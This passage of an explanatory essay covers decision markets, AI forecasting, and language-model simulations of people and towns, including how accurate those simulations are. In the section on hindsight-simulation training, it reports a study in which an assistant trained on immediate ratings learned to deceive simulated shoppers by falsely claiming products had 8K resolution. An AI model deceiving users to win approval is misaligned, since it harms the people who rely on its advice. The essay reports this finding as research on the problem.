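Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't fix this. The example uses two coins, each with its own market in contracts that pay \$1 for heads. The organiser will flip the coin with the higher price and refund the trades on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B if traders may find out which kind of coin it is before the market closes. If B turns out to be the heads coin, its price will rise sharply and she will win \$1. If it turns out to be the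 tails coin, its price will collapse and her trade will be refunded. When Bolton Bailey ran this experiment and revealed the answer a day before closing, traders did bid B far above A.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson agrees that such prices are biased, but says the bias arises only if new information arrives after traders set a price and before somebody decides. An organisation can avoid it by announcing when it will decide and acting on the prices at that moment. If it doesn't know when it will want to decide, it can open a market before each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson adds that people who know what the decision-makers know should be free to trade. In the example of the towns, if traders already know that times are good, both contracts will imply a 70% chance of success.

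The essay *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that markets can create the bias by themselves. Suppose someone proposes a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity, and it would do slightly more harm than good. Traders may assume that a market would approve such a monument only if the economy was strong. They would then pay more for the contracts that pay out after approval, and the bull would be built.

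This argument works only if traders learn something about the economy from approval that the last prices before it didn't reflect. If those prices already reflected everything that any trader knew, a harmful bull should lose. Real markets probably fall somewhere in between, and the disagreement seems to be over how far they fall short of Hanson's ideal, on which there is little evidence. The essay cites markets that Ford ran in the mid-2000s to predict which car features customers would like if the company tested them. Unpopular features traded too high, but Ford may have cancelled the markets for features that it never showed to customers, so the data don't settle much.

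The most reliable way to separate a policy's effect from the reasons for adopting it is to make some decisions at random. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise accept, because dropping an occasional good idea does less harm than carrying out bad ones. If a market is almost certain to approve a proposal, nearly every rejection will be random, and the market price conditional on rejection will be a fair guide to what would happen without the policy.

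The towns show what can go wrong when approval is less certain. Out of the 500 towns that wanted the policy, a 5% lottery stops 25. If we add these to the 500 towns that never wanted it, the success rate without the policy rises only from 38% to about 39%, so the policy still appears to help. But if we look at the 25 towns alone, we expect 62% of them to succeed, the same as among the towns that went ahead, which correctly shows that the policy has no effect. So the organiser has to keep the random cases separate, and a market has to pay out on them.

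*Futarchy is parasitic* objects that settling bets only on randomly made decisions would make manipulation cheap. Suppose that 1% of decisions are random and that officials otherwise follow the higher price 80% of the time. A contractor who bids up its own proposal would win the contract in about 79% of cases and risk losing its bets in only 0.5%. By the essay's arithmetic, it could stake nearly 160 times the value of the contract and still profit on average. Honest traders would have little reason to bet against it, since their money would be tied up in bets that almost never pay. Organisers could tie up less money by letting people use the same funds in many markets of which only one will count. Randomising also means that a lottery would overrule some residents' council, which may be acceptable for grants to raise houses but is hard to imagine for relocating a whole town.

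### Forecasts that nobody can score

AI forecasters improved partly because the world kept marking their work. Policy forecasts get much less of this feedback. Delta had four strategies and can follow only one of them at a time, so most of the conditional forecasts about them would never receive a score. The missing scores aren't a random sample either. If a forecaster is far too gloomy about managed retreat, the council may reject retreat for that reason, and nobody will discover the error. (Forecasts can also change the outcome they describe, which a later section covers.)

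Similarly, a good forecasting record over four months is, for now, weak evidence of accuracy over forty years. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, while Delta was planning for 2100. Alexander knows of one study of forecasts made 25 years ahead, and its forecasters were people. He describes an ideal test in which researchers remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and ask it to predict them.

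Advice that helps with short-term questions could hurt forecasts of a policy's effects. Metaculus's prompt favours the status quo, which a policy is meant to change. Forecasters may also go wrong when there are few good precedents, as with progress in AI. Alexander reports that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated that progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

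Someone also has to choose the measure of success in advance, because a forecasting question can't be scored without one. Flooded houses are easy to count, but Delta's residents also wanted a town that still felt like theirs. Forecasts about that can't be scored until someone chooses a measure for it, such as the share of households still living within a kilometre of their old neighbours. The choice of measure may decide the result. Retreat will probably do well if the council counts flooded houses and badly if it counts people who live by the sea. A conditional forecast can show residents what they would gain or lose on each measure, but this assumes that the measures capture what they care about.

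### Training AI on simulated consequences

Some researchers want to use previews to train AIs to give advice that turns out well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually rate an answer as soon as they have read it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a model for making people too optimistic. In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, raters see a simulated outcome before they rate the answer.

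They trained small language models as shopping assistants, and ran similar tests on restaurant recommendations and course advice. In the shopping task, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses between three products or buys nothing. The assistant can see which products have the feature, but the customer has to ask. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the results of the purchase and gave the ratings. One version of the assistant learned from ratings given before the customer found out what she had bought, and the other from ratings given afterwards.

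The version trained on immediate ratings learned to mislead simulated customers. It claimed that products had 8K resolution when none did, and the customers grew more satisfied as their purchases got worse. The version trained on hindsight told customers that no product met their requirement.

Liang and colleagues then tested both versions on 200 people. Utility was −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest available price. People who used the hindsight version had an average utility of 0.43 and a regret rate of 0.23, compared with −0.16 and 0.64 for the other version. Right after the conversation, the two groups had been almost equally satisfied, at 3.69 and 3.74 out of 5, so people couldn't tell good advice from bad until they saw the outcome.

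The authors argue that the method works even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the simulator doesn't treat the assistant's claims as evidence about the product, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. This is an advantage, but the assistant could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. That hardly matters in the shop example, where a table records which televisions have 8K resolution. No such table exists for managed retreat, and the authors acknowledge that long causal chains would need a more elaborate simulation.

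*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to policy by trying to forecast the consequences of advice. A language model lists events that could follow from a piece of advice, then events that could follow from those, and so on. It labels each event by likelihood, severity and whether it would happen within days, months or years. The system selects the most likely and most serious events, identifies groups they would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities, and has the model describe each group's concerns. The advising model uses these forecasts and concerns to rewrite its advice. The researchers then train it to prefer the rewritten answers, so that it no longer needs the simulation.

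GPT-4o judged which of two answers was safer. With a 13-billion-parameter model as the adviser, the simulation's answers beat those from a debate between several models 92% of the time on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. On WildGuardMix, where long stories often disguise the harm, they won 54% of the time and lost 25%. The team also wrote 100 innocent-looking prompts with harmful indirect consequences, and reported that recognition of the harm improved by more than 20%. But the annotators who labelled these prompts had first read a language model's account of what might go wrong, which may favour a system that reasons in the same way.

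These results show that thinking about consequences makes a model more cautious, as judged by another model, but not that the predicted consequences would happen. The only comparison with history uses the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The researchers left names and dates out of their description of the plan to cheat on emissions tests, and the simulation predicted investigations and public outrage. But the scandal is so well known that the model may have recognised it anyway.

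Sun and colleagues classified 71.6% of the errors they found in the simulated chains of events as failures of cause and effect. The system also has no numerical probabilities for moving from one event to the next. It simulates how small business owners would feel about an event but not what they would do about it, such as closing their shops or voting out the council, which might change everything that follows.

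## Building a simulated society from language models

Unlike Sun and colleagues' system, a generative social simulation lets people's reactions change the situation that everybody faces next. If some households in Delta accept a buyout, their neighbours will see empty houses the following year and may decide differently as a result.

*SOCIOVERSE2* (2026), by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, describes a general-purpose framework for building such simulations, and the steps below mostly follow it.

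### Drawing the population

The builder first needs a set of simulated people who resemble the real population. Census tables usually give totals, such as how many residents rent and how many are over 50, but each agent needs a specific combination of traits. Survey records show how traits combine in individuals, but only for the traits the survey covered. A language model can invent as many people as the builder wants, but they may not resemble real people. Interviews provide the most detail but take the longest.

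SocioVerse2 has about 10.4 million searchable records. About 97% are profiles of real users of X and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, which a language model has labelled with characteristics such as age and income. Social media users aren't typical of the general population, so the system uses iterative proportional fitting to reweight the profiles to match the census.

Suppose a pool of 100 people contains 60 under age 50 and 50 renters, but according to the census it should contain 40 and 30. The program scales the two age groups to match the census, then does the same for renters and owners. The second adjustment slightly changes the age totals, so the program repeats both steps until both sets of totals match the census.

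| | In the pool | After fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50, rents | 40 | 20.8 |
| Under 50, owns | 20 | 19.2 |
| 50 or over, rents | 10 | 9.2 |
| 50 or over, owns | 30 | 50.8 |

The fitted population matches both census totals, but it keeps the pool's link between age and renting. The odds of renting are six times higher for the younger group both before and after fitting. If that link is weaker in Delta than among social media users, the simulated town will have too many young renters and too many older people who don't rent, even though both totals are right.

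When a characteristic doesn't appear in any pool, SocioVerse2 has a model fill it in to fit the rest of the person's profile, and records that the model supplied it. If a whole group of residents is missing, the researcher can add invented people, labelled as such, or leave the group out and report the gap.

### One step of the simulation

Each agent has a memory and a profile, a short description of the person. In SocioVerse2, the memory lists the agent's own actions over the last eight steps by default. The builder also defines an environment, which includes physical things, such as housing and transit, and information, such as news and messages. Finally, the builder decides who can influence whom. Agents may hear from those who live nearby, from their contacts in a social network, or from nobody.

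The simulation then repeats one loop:

```
people = draw_population(census_totals)
world  = starting_conditions()

for step in 1 to last_step:
    world = add_scheduled_events(world, step)
    for each person in people:
        view = what_this_person_can_see(world, person)
        action[person] = ask_model(profile, memory, view)
    world = carry_out(world, action)
    save(step, action, world)
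    add each person's action to their memory
```

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the loop with households in Chicago that decide at each step whether to move. At step 2, a scheduled event adds two transit stations to one census tract (a small area used for census counts). News goes out to the whole city, and a notice goes to one ward. A household in another ward sees only the news, and the model returns its action in a fixed format, with a destination and a reason. One household moves because the safety of its new tract makes up for having few neighbours of its own racial group.

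In this example, 93 households want to move, but the program limits how many can move at once and carries out only 37 of the moves. It then recalculates the racial make-up of the affected tracts, and the households see the new figures at the next step. The simulated city's behaviour therefore depends on both the language model's answers and the ordinary code around it.

### Testing a policy with two branches

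To test a policy, a researcher runs the simulation up to the point where the policy would begin and then splits it into two branches. SocioVerse2 makes the split by replaying the recorded actions, without calling the model again, so both branches have the same people, history and memories. The researcher adds the policy to one branch, as an event or an announcement, and lets both continue.

If Y is the outcome of interest, such as the number of households that have left the flood zone, the effect at step t is the difference between the branches:

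Δ(t) = Y(t, with the policy) − Y(t, without it)

Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the policy alone. That claim is too strong for a single pair of runs, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so two branches would drift apart even if neither had the policy. The researcher therefore has to run each branch many times and compare the two sets of results.

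Suppose that in 100 runs without a buyout programme an average of 120 households leave Delta's flood zone, with a standard deviation of 15. In 100 runs with the programme, the average is 150 and the standard deviation is 20. The difference is 30 households, with a standard error of √(15²/100 + 20²/100) = 2.5, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 25 to 35. The council should also look for outcomes that these averages don't show, such as the local school closing in eight of the runs with buyouts and in none of the others.

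This method avoids the problem with the 1,000 towns, where towns in good times were more likely to adopt the policy, because the researcher imposes the policy regardless of the times. But the result measures the policy's effect only in the simulation. Even with 10,000 runs of each branch, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.25 households, the estimate could be badly wrong if the simulated residents cared less about their homes than the real ones do. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish simulated effects from real ones, and say that claims about real effects need evidence from outside the simulation.

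The prompt can also make the two branches differ by more than the policy. Buyouts probably tend to follow floods in a language model's training text, so an agent that reads about a buyout offer in one branch may act as though the town had just flooded. The builder can reduce this risk by describing the town's recent floods in both branches, but can't list everything a model might infer from an announcement.

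### A village, a panel and a city

The best-known early example is Generative Agents, from 2023, in which language models played 25 characters in a hand-built village. The program stored each character's experiences as text, retrieved the relevant ones when the character had to act, and had the model draw general conclusions from them. In Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, Joon Sung Park, who led the work, recalls that a café owner called Isabella spent the day before Valentine's Day gathering supplies for a party and telling her customers about it. The simulation showed that agents could pass on news and coordinate plausibly, but there was no real village to compare it with.

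Park's next project, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), started with real people. Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults, using quotas to roughly match the population in age, race, region, education and other traits. Each person talked for about two hours to an AI interviewer, which followed a script that sociologists had written for another project. The interviewer began by asking for the person's life story. After each answer, it either moved on or asked a follow-up question. If someone described their job by saying "I am a dentist", it might move on, but if they mentioned enjoying nature in New Hampshire, it might ask about their favourite trails. Interviews averaged 82 follow-up questions and about 6,500 words from the participant.

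To build an agent, the researchers gave a language model the whole transcript. They also had the model write notes on the transcript in the roles of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. When a survey question came in, the system chose the most relevant expert's notes and added them to the transcript. It then asked the model to:

- describe the sort of person who would choose each answer
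- consider why this participant might choose it
- decide which answer fits best
- predict the participant's response

The original agents ran on GPT-4o. In an updated version of the study, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and compared five ways of describing a person: basic demographics, a paragraph the person had written, the interview, the person's survey answers, and the interview and survey together. Agents given both the interview and the survey came closest to people's real survey answers. Interviews are expensive, at \$60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, but they may not need to be so long, since agents did only slightly worse when the researchers deleted a random 80% of the transcript.

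These agents answer questions one at a time and never interact, so they are a panel of simulated respondents rather than a society. A panel could estimate how many people in Delta would accept a buyout today, but not how many would change their minds after their neighbours left.

SocioVerse2's Chicago simulation does include that kind of feedback, for a city of 2,654,858 people. Zhang and colleagues sorted the population into 241 archetypes by race, income, family type and type of neighbourhood, and represented it with 19,235 household agents, each standing for about 138 residents. At each of 15 steps, the simulation uses the language model to determine whether a household is content and where it might move. Asking both questions separately for every agent would take about 577,000 calls. Instead, agents of the same archetype in the same tract share a call and draw their individual actions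 from the answer, which reduces the total to about 275,000.

This shortcut removes some of the individuality that language models were supposed to add. Two households of the same archetype in the same tract face the same odds of moving, even if one has a sick parent next door. Any error in the model's output for an archetype also affects every household assigned to it.

The researchers started with the racial geography of the 2010 census and moved 15% of households at random, after which the simulated city partly returned to its old pattern. They had given every archetype an ideal share of neighbours from its own group, along with weights for seven concerns such as safety and housing cost, based on published sociology. They nevertheless say that the racial groups' different preferences arose "without any hand-coded preference rule". In tests on part of the city, segregation fell instead of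 recovering when they removed race from the prompt, and it rose above the census level when they removed the limits on moving. Much of the result therefore seems to come from the researchers' inputs. Transit and housing policies could be added to the model as scheduled events, but the main results don't measure the effect of any policy.

Zhang and colleagues do report a comparison of social media policies, from an earlier study of the MeToo movement. That study saved money in a different way, by having language models play 300 influential users and using simple mathematical rules to update the opinions of 700 others. The researchers tried showing users opposing opinions, showing them neutral ones, and opening public spaces for discussion. All three made users' posts less similar to what those users had been reading, and the public spaces did so with the least toxicity. Influential users could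 sway ordinary ones but not the other way round, so the simulation couldn't show a backlash from ordinary users changing influential users' minds.

A language model isn't always worth using. When one replaced the rule in Schelling's model of segregation, the simulated residents still ended up completely segregated. Telling them about moving costs and patience delayed this from step 12 to step 18 but didn't change the final pattern. Anyone interested only in that pattern could have used the one-line rule at almost no cost. A language model is more useful when people's reactions depend on something hard to reduce to a rule, such as the wording of a letter from the council.

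### Dutch tenants and energy renovation

Landlords who want to insulate homes or replace gas heating need their tenants' cooperation, but even tenants who like the idea may worry about higher rent, months of building work or having to move out temporarily. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents* (2026), by Xia, Horian and colleagues, tries to simulate tenants' attitudes using a survey of 1,068 tenants in the Netherlands, who rated their concerns about renovation and the benefits they cared about on a five-point scale.

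The researchers told the model to answer as one specific resident and gave it two short descriptions of that person. The first was one of seven types that differ in what puts them off renovation. The "Financial Sensitive" type, for example, generally supports it but fears a higher rent and needs "clear reassurance" about money. The second was one of five types that differ in the benefits they want, such as the "Immediate Utility Seekers", who care about comfort, health and lower energy use. The prompt then told the model to think briefly about the burden, the uncertainty and the personal gains, and to lean positive when direct benefits were clear, lean negative when burdens or costs were clear, and stay neutral when information was unclear. A survey question followed, such as how much the tenant cared about having a home that was warmer in winter and cooler in summer.

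The study compared ways of building the simulated tenants. It didn't compare any policy interventions, although its title suggests it did. GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model by 2026, answered without the descriptions, with them, and with the instructions for thinking added. Two small open models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered with the full prompt before and after training on 4,600 of the real answers. Xia and colleagues checked the results against the nearly 20,000 remaining real answers about attitudes.

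Adding the descriptions reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's average error from 1.48 points to 1.09 on the five-point scale, and adding the instructions as well reduced it to 1.03. The best trained model, a version of Llama, had an average error of 0.87, and 78% of its answers were within one point of the tenant's.

A program that always gave the middle answer, "3", would have a smaller average error than all three versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and do almost as well as the best trained model. Tenants chose "3" 36% of the time, and the paper's figures for the other answers imply that the program's average error would be about 0.91. It would be within one point 73% of the time. The paper doesn't compare its models with such a program.

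The test may also have been too easy. An earlier study had derived the types from tenants' answers about the benefits and barriers of renovation, which the simulated tenants also had to predict. Xia and colleagues used a program that predicts a tenant's type from other facts, such as age and household. But they also say they assigned types according to each tenant's "observed survey pattern". If that pattern included the answers in the test, the prompt partly revealed them.

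A housing association could use this to test a policy by asking the simulated tenants about the same renovation with and without a guarantee that the rent won't rise. "Financial Sensitive" tenants would probably welcome the guarantee, but only because their description says they need reassurance about money. To find out whether the simulation predicts how real tenants react, the association would have to make the two offers to randomly chosen groups of them and compare the results. It would also have to let the simulated tenants talk to each other to learn whether one angry household could turn a whole building against the plan.

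### Who uses simulated people

Park is now chief executive of Simile, a company that sells access to simulated populations, so he has a financial interest in the method his research supports. According to The New York Times' *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), customers choose a population on a website and run a simulation on it. The price depends partly on the number of agents, which can be in the millions. The article lists Aaru, Helm, Artificial Societies and Rehearsals as competitors.

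In the most specific reported use, the American pharmacy and health company CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's simulated people in autumn 2025 to work out how to get patients to take their medicine (The Next Web, 2026). The same article lists the consulting firm Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront as clients, and SiliconANGLE (2026) adds the Australian telecoms company Telstra. These reports show that large businesses use the product, but not whether more patients took their medicine.

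Simile advertises a simulation platform based on a nationally representative panel from the polling firm Gallup. Its website quotes a CVS executive who likes being able to "fail safely in a controlled environment". Simile also says that its model can help executives prepare for calls with investors. An executive's satisfaction is evidence that the tool is convenient, but the shopping experiment with hindsight ratings found that people can be just as satisfied with bad advice until they see the outcome.

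All the clients named here are businesses, and most of the uses are market research. Park told The New York Times that he planned to develop "dynamic simulations" that follow agents over time, for example as they try a product for a week. A council considering a retreat would need a similar simulation that spans decades and includes neighbours who react to each other.

Park also said, "The larger the panel, the higher the price." A larger panel reduces random noise and lets researchers study smaller groups, but it doesn't correct the model's biases, and neither does running a simulation more times.

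## How accurate simulated people and societies are

The best-known figure for the accuracy of simulated people is 85%, from the original version of the study in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans. According to *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the simulated respondents reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later.

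### What the 85% means

The figure isn't the share of answers that the simulation got right. People often answer the same question differently a fortnight later, so the researchers divided the simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = (simulation's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with herself)

If a simulation matches 68% of a woman's survey answers, and she repeats 80% of them when she retakes the survey, the ratio of the two is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

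Park and colleagues have since rewritten the paper. It has a new title, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and its abstract no longer mentions 85%. The abstract now gives the raw accuracy next to people's own consistency, which was 79.5%. Dividing the new results, from Claude Opus 5.5, by 79.5% gives ratios like the old one:

| How the answers were predicted | Correct | Ratio |
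|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
| Always the sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.92 |

Even weak methods score high on this ratio. A program that uses no information about individuals and always picks the most common answer scores 0.75. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that program's accuracy and people's own consistency a simulation closes. Simulations based on the interview close half of the gap, and those based on both the interview and the survey close two thirds.

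The ratio can also exceed 1. Suppose a resident has an 80% chance of saying yes to a buyout each time she is asked, and otherwise says no. Two of her answers will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A program that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time, for a ratio of 80/68, or 1.18. So a simulation could match people's own consistency and still have a lot of room to improve.

Simulated respondents might also do well because the interviews already contained the answers. Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions for overlap and dropped 27 survey questions. They estimate that interviewees still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Using interviews this way is legitimate, but it makes accuracy depend on whether the person happened to talk about something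 relevant.

An ordinary statistical program predicted 72.6% of answers correctly, about as well as the best of these simulations. But the program was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. The language model wasn't, so it can also try to predict answers to questions nobody has answered yet, which a preview usually requires.

### Questions that nobody has answered yet

Olivier Toubia and colleagues built the Twin-2K-500 dataset by asking about 2,000 Americans more than 500 questions each, on topics including personality and prices. Simulated respondents based on these answers reached a normalised accuracy of 88% on questions the researchers had held back.

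Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, where "digital twins" are simulated respondents. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on topics such as privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm, and put the same questions to their digital twins. They compared the answers on 164 outcomes and gave partial credit for near misses, so an answer one point off on a seven-point scale scored 0.833.

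| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The correlation measures how well the simulation predicts who will score higher than whom on a question. It is 0 if the simulated scores are unrelated to the real ones and 1 if they rise exactly in step with them. A correlation of 0.197 means the simulated answers account for about 4% of the variation between people.

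The 500 answers improved the correlation but barely changed the accuracy. To explain how this can happen, Peng and colleagues use an example of two people of similar age, income and politics, who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A simulation based on demographics might give both a 3. With more information, it might give them 3 and 5, which is still one point off for each person but correctly shows which of them feels less in control.

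Newer models didn't solve the problem. The team also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat GPT-4.1 overall.

Other results are much better. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) simulated 500 members of a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-back questions. The best correlation was 0.59. Park and colleagues ran another of Peng's checks, which tests whether a simulated person is closer to the real person than to the model's generic answer. Peng's simulated people failed it, but Park's passed when they had both the interview and the survey, matching the real person 73% of the time and the generic answer 64%.

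The most likely explanation for the gap is how closely the new questions relate to what the model has been told. In the German test, the held-back questions came from the same survey as the answers in the prompt, and a person's job is a good guide to their working hours. Peng's studies were new, and many used material that the participants had never seen. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports a similar pattern. Its simulated sample came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, a question that pollsters ask constantly, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or more obscure questions. Morris, Leff and Enns work for a company that polls real people, so they have an interest in this result. Park and two of his co-authors founded Simile, so they also have an interest in theirs.

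People's choices with money also seem hard to predict from what they say. Park's participants played five economic games for real stakes, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation that used the interview and survey was off by 0.29 on average, slightly more than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everybody.

This is a problem for a council that wants to preview managed retreat, because few residents will have said anything about it before, and deciding whether to sell a house involves a great deal of money.

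### Averages, spread and groups

Errors about individual residents often don't cancel out, so simulations can also be wrong about the average, which may be all a council needs. In Peng's studies, the average simulated answer differed from the average human answer by 0.352 standard deviations. The average of a random sample of *n* people has a typical error of 1/√*n* standard deviations, so the simulated panel was roughly as accurate as a survey of eight people. Park's best simulations were off by 0.16 standard deviations on a different set of questions, making them about as accurate as a survey of 40 people.

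Some of the model's biases matter directly for policy. Peng's simulated people trusted others more than the real ones did, and were more willing to pay taxes for other people's healthcare, more supportive of government regulation of fees, and more comfortable with algorithms that decide whom to hire. A preview made with them could make a programme look popular because the simulated public is unusually trusting.

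Simulated people also disagree with each other too little. James Bisbee and colleagues showed this in 2024 with an early version of ChatGPT, and found that small changes to the prompt altered its answers. Peng and colleagues found less variation among simulated people than among real ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park's study, the spread of answers was 70% of the real spread when the model had only demographics, and 87% when it had the interview and survey. If 5% of Delta's residents would lie down in front of the bulldozers, a simulation of Delta might include no one who would.

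Superficial features of a prompt, such as the order and labels of the options, can change a model's answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite an experiment in which GPT-4 picked whichever option came first 63% of the time, and preferred an option labelled B to one labelled C 74% of the time.

Simulations tend to exaggerate differences between groups and understate differences between individuals. Park and colleagues measured how closely people's attitudes follow their political ideology. The average correlation was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.57 in the simulation based on demographics and 0.38 in the one based on the interview and survey. Simulated conservatives and liberals therefore hold the expected opinions more consistently than real ones do. Pew Research Center, which also polls real people, reports that AI-generated estimates stereotype groups and represent Democrats' views better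 than Republicans'. Park's recent simulations show almost no overall lean towards either side, so this partisan bias may be fading.

Models can also imitate some people more accurately than others. Peng's simulations were better for people with more education and higher incomes. Park's richer simulations reduced those gaps to about the size of the differences in how consistent people in those groups were themselves. This suggests that good interviews can fix much of the problem, though a council would still want to know whether anyone had interviewed the tenants.

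### Predicting the effects of experiments

The evidence so far concerns what people think now, but a preview has to predict what would change if a council did something. The evidence on predicting change is more encouraging. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments with a total of 119,330 American participants. In a typical survey experiment, researchers show different messages to randomly assigned groups and compare their answers. The team had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans under each condition, then predicted the effect by subtracting one condition's average answer from the other's.

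GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the 469 real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just remembering the results. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects.

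Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their sizes wrong. If three messages raise support for a dike by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a simulation predicts 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is a perfect 1. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. Park and colleagues found the same with five experiments and a much newer model. Simulations based on demographics exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2. Those based on the interview and survey exaggerated them by 4.9, even though their predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the real effects.

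Part of the exaggeration arises because simulated people disagree with each other less than real people do. Researchers usually divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers, so if the simulated spread is 70% of the real one, the same difference in averages looks 1.4 times as large. That is far short of 8.2, so simulated people must also react more strongly than real people, perhaps because they read every message attentively and have nothing else going on in their lives.

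The ratio of simulated to real effects varies, so a council can't correct a simulation by dividing every effect by five. One of Park's experiments had almost no effect on real people (0.04 standard deviations), but simulations based on demographics produced a clear positive effect and those based on the survey alone produced a clear negative one.

Telling strong interventions from weak ones across 70 unrelated studies is also easier than ranking similar options. Megastudies, which test many treatments against one another on the same outcome, more closely resemble the choice a council faces. In 15 of these, with 606 effects, Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts, which suggests that experts find this hard too.

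### One threshold in a crowd

In a survey experiment, each person answers alone, but when people react to each other, a simulation can be completely wrong about the group even if it is right about nearly every individual.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic example in 1978. A hundred people stand in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before she joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which makes two, so the person with threshold 2 joins. Eventually all 100 are rioting.

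If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody else would join a single rioter, and the riot would end there. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. A simulation of the original crowd that made just this error would have 99 people exactly right and the other off by one, which is far more accurate than any result above, yet it would predict one rioter instead of 100.

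The known flaws of simulated people would make this worse. Suppose a simulation got the average threshold right but reproduced only 70% of the spread, as Park's did with demographics. The thresholds would then run from about 15 to 84, so nobody would start and the simulated square would stay quiet in every run. Even with 87% of the spread, the lowest threshold would be about 6, so still nobody would start. A crowd's behavior can depend on its few most extreme members, and language models tend to leave those people out.

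Granovetter designed his crowd to be fragile. If there were ten people at each threshold from 0 to 9, ten would start at once, everyone else would join, and changing one person's threshold would make no difference. Some real situations are probably like that, and a rough simulation may be good enough for them. Others may be close to a tipping point. If households in Delta decide whether to leave partly by counting the empty houses on their street, a buyout programme could empty a whole street or move only one family. A researcher can look for tipping points by changing the simulated agents slightly and seeing whether the outcome changes sharply. But this test only finds tipping points in the simulated town, and the real town's may be somewhere else.

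### Looking real and being right

The builders of a simulated society have to check both its individual members and the society as a whole. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed how builders do this and found that studies often rely on whether the output looks right to a reader, or on outcomes only loosely connected to the process the simulation is supposed to represent.

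Older agent-based models were also hard to validate. Larooij and Törnberg recount that researchers could almost never replicate them, and that some findings turned out to be caused by software bugs. But anyone could read Schelling's rule and see why a counter moved, whereas it is practically impossible to say why a language model gives a particular answer to a prompt. Language models are also trained on social science. If simulated households sort themselves by race, the model may be reproducing a pattern from textbooks, including Schelling's, rather than one that arose from the households' interactions.

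Simulated conversation can look real. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 people read pairs of Reddit discussions on the same topic, one real and one written by a language model, and tried to pick the real one. They were wrong 39% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The models did this well even though the prompts gave them no personalities to work with. Llama 3 fooled readers more often than GPT-4o did, and readers who were good at the task most often recognised the AI by its tone, such as the lack of sarcasm and jokes. But a simulated discussion that sounds like Reddit may not change people's minds the way Reddit does.

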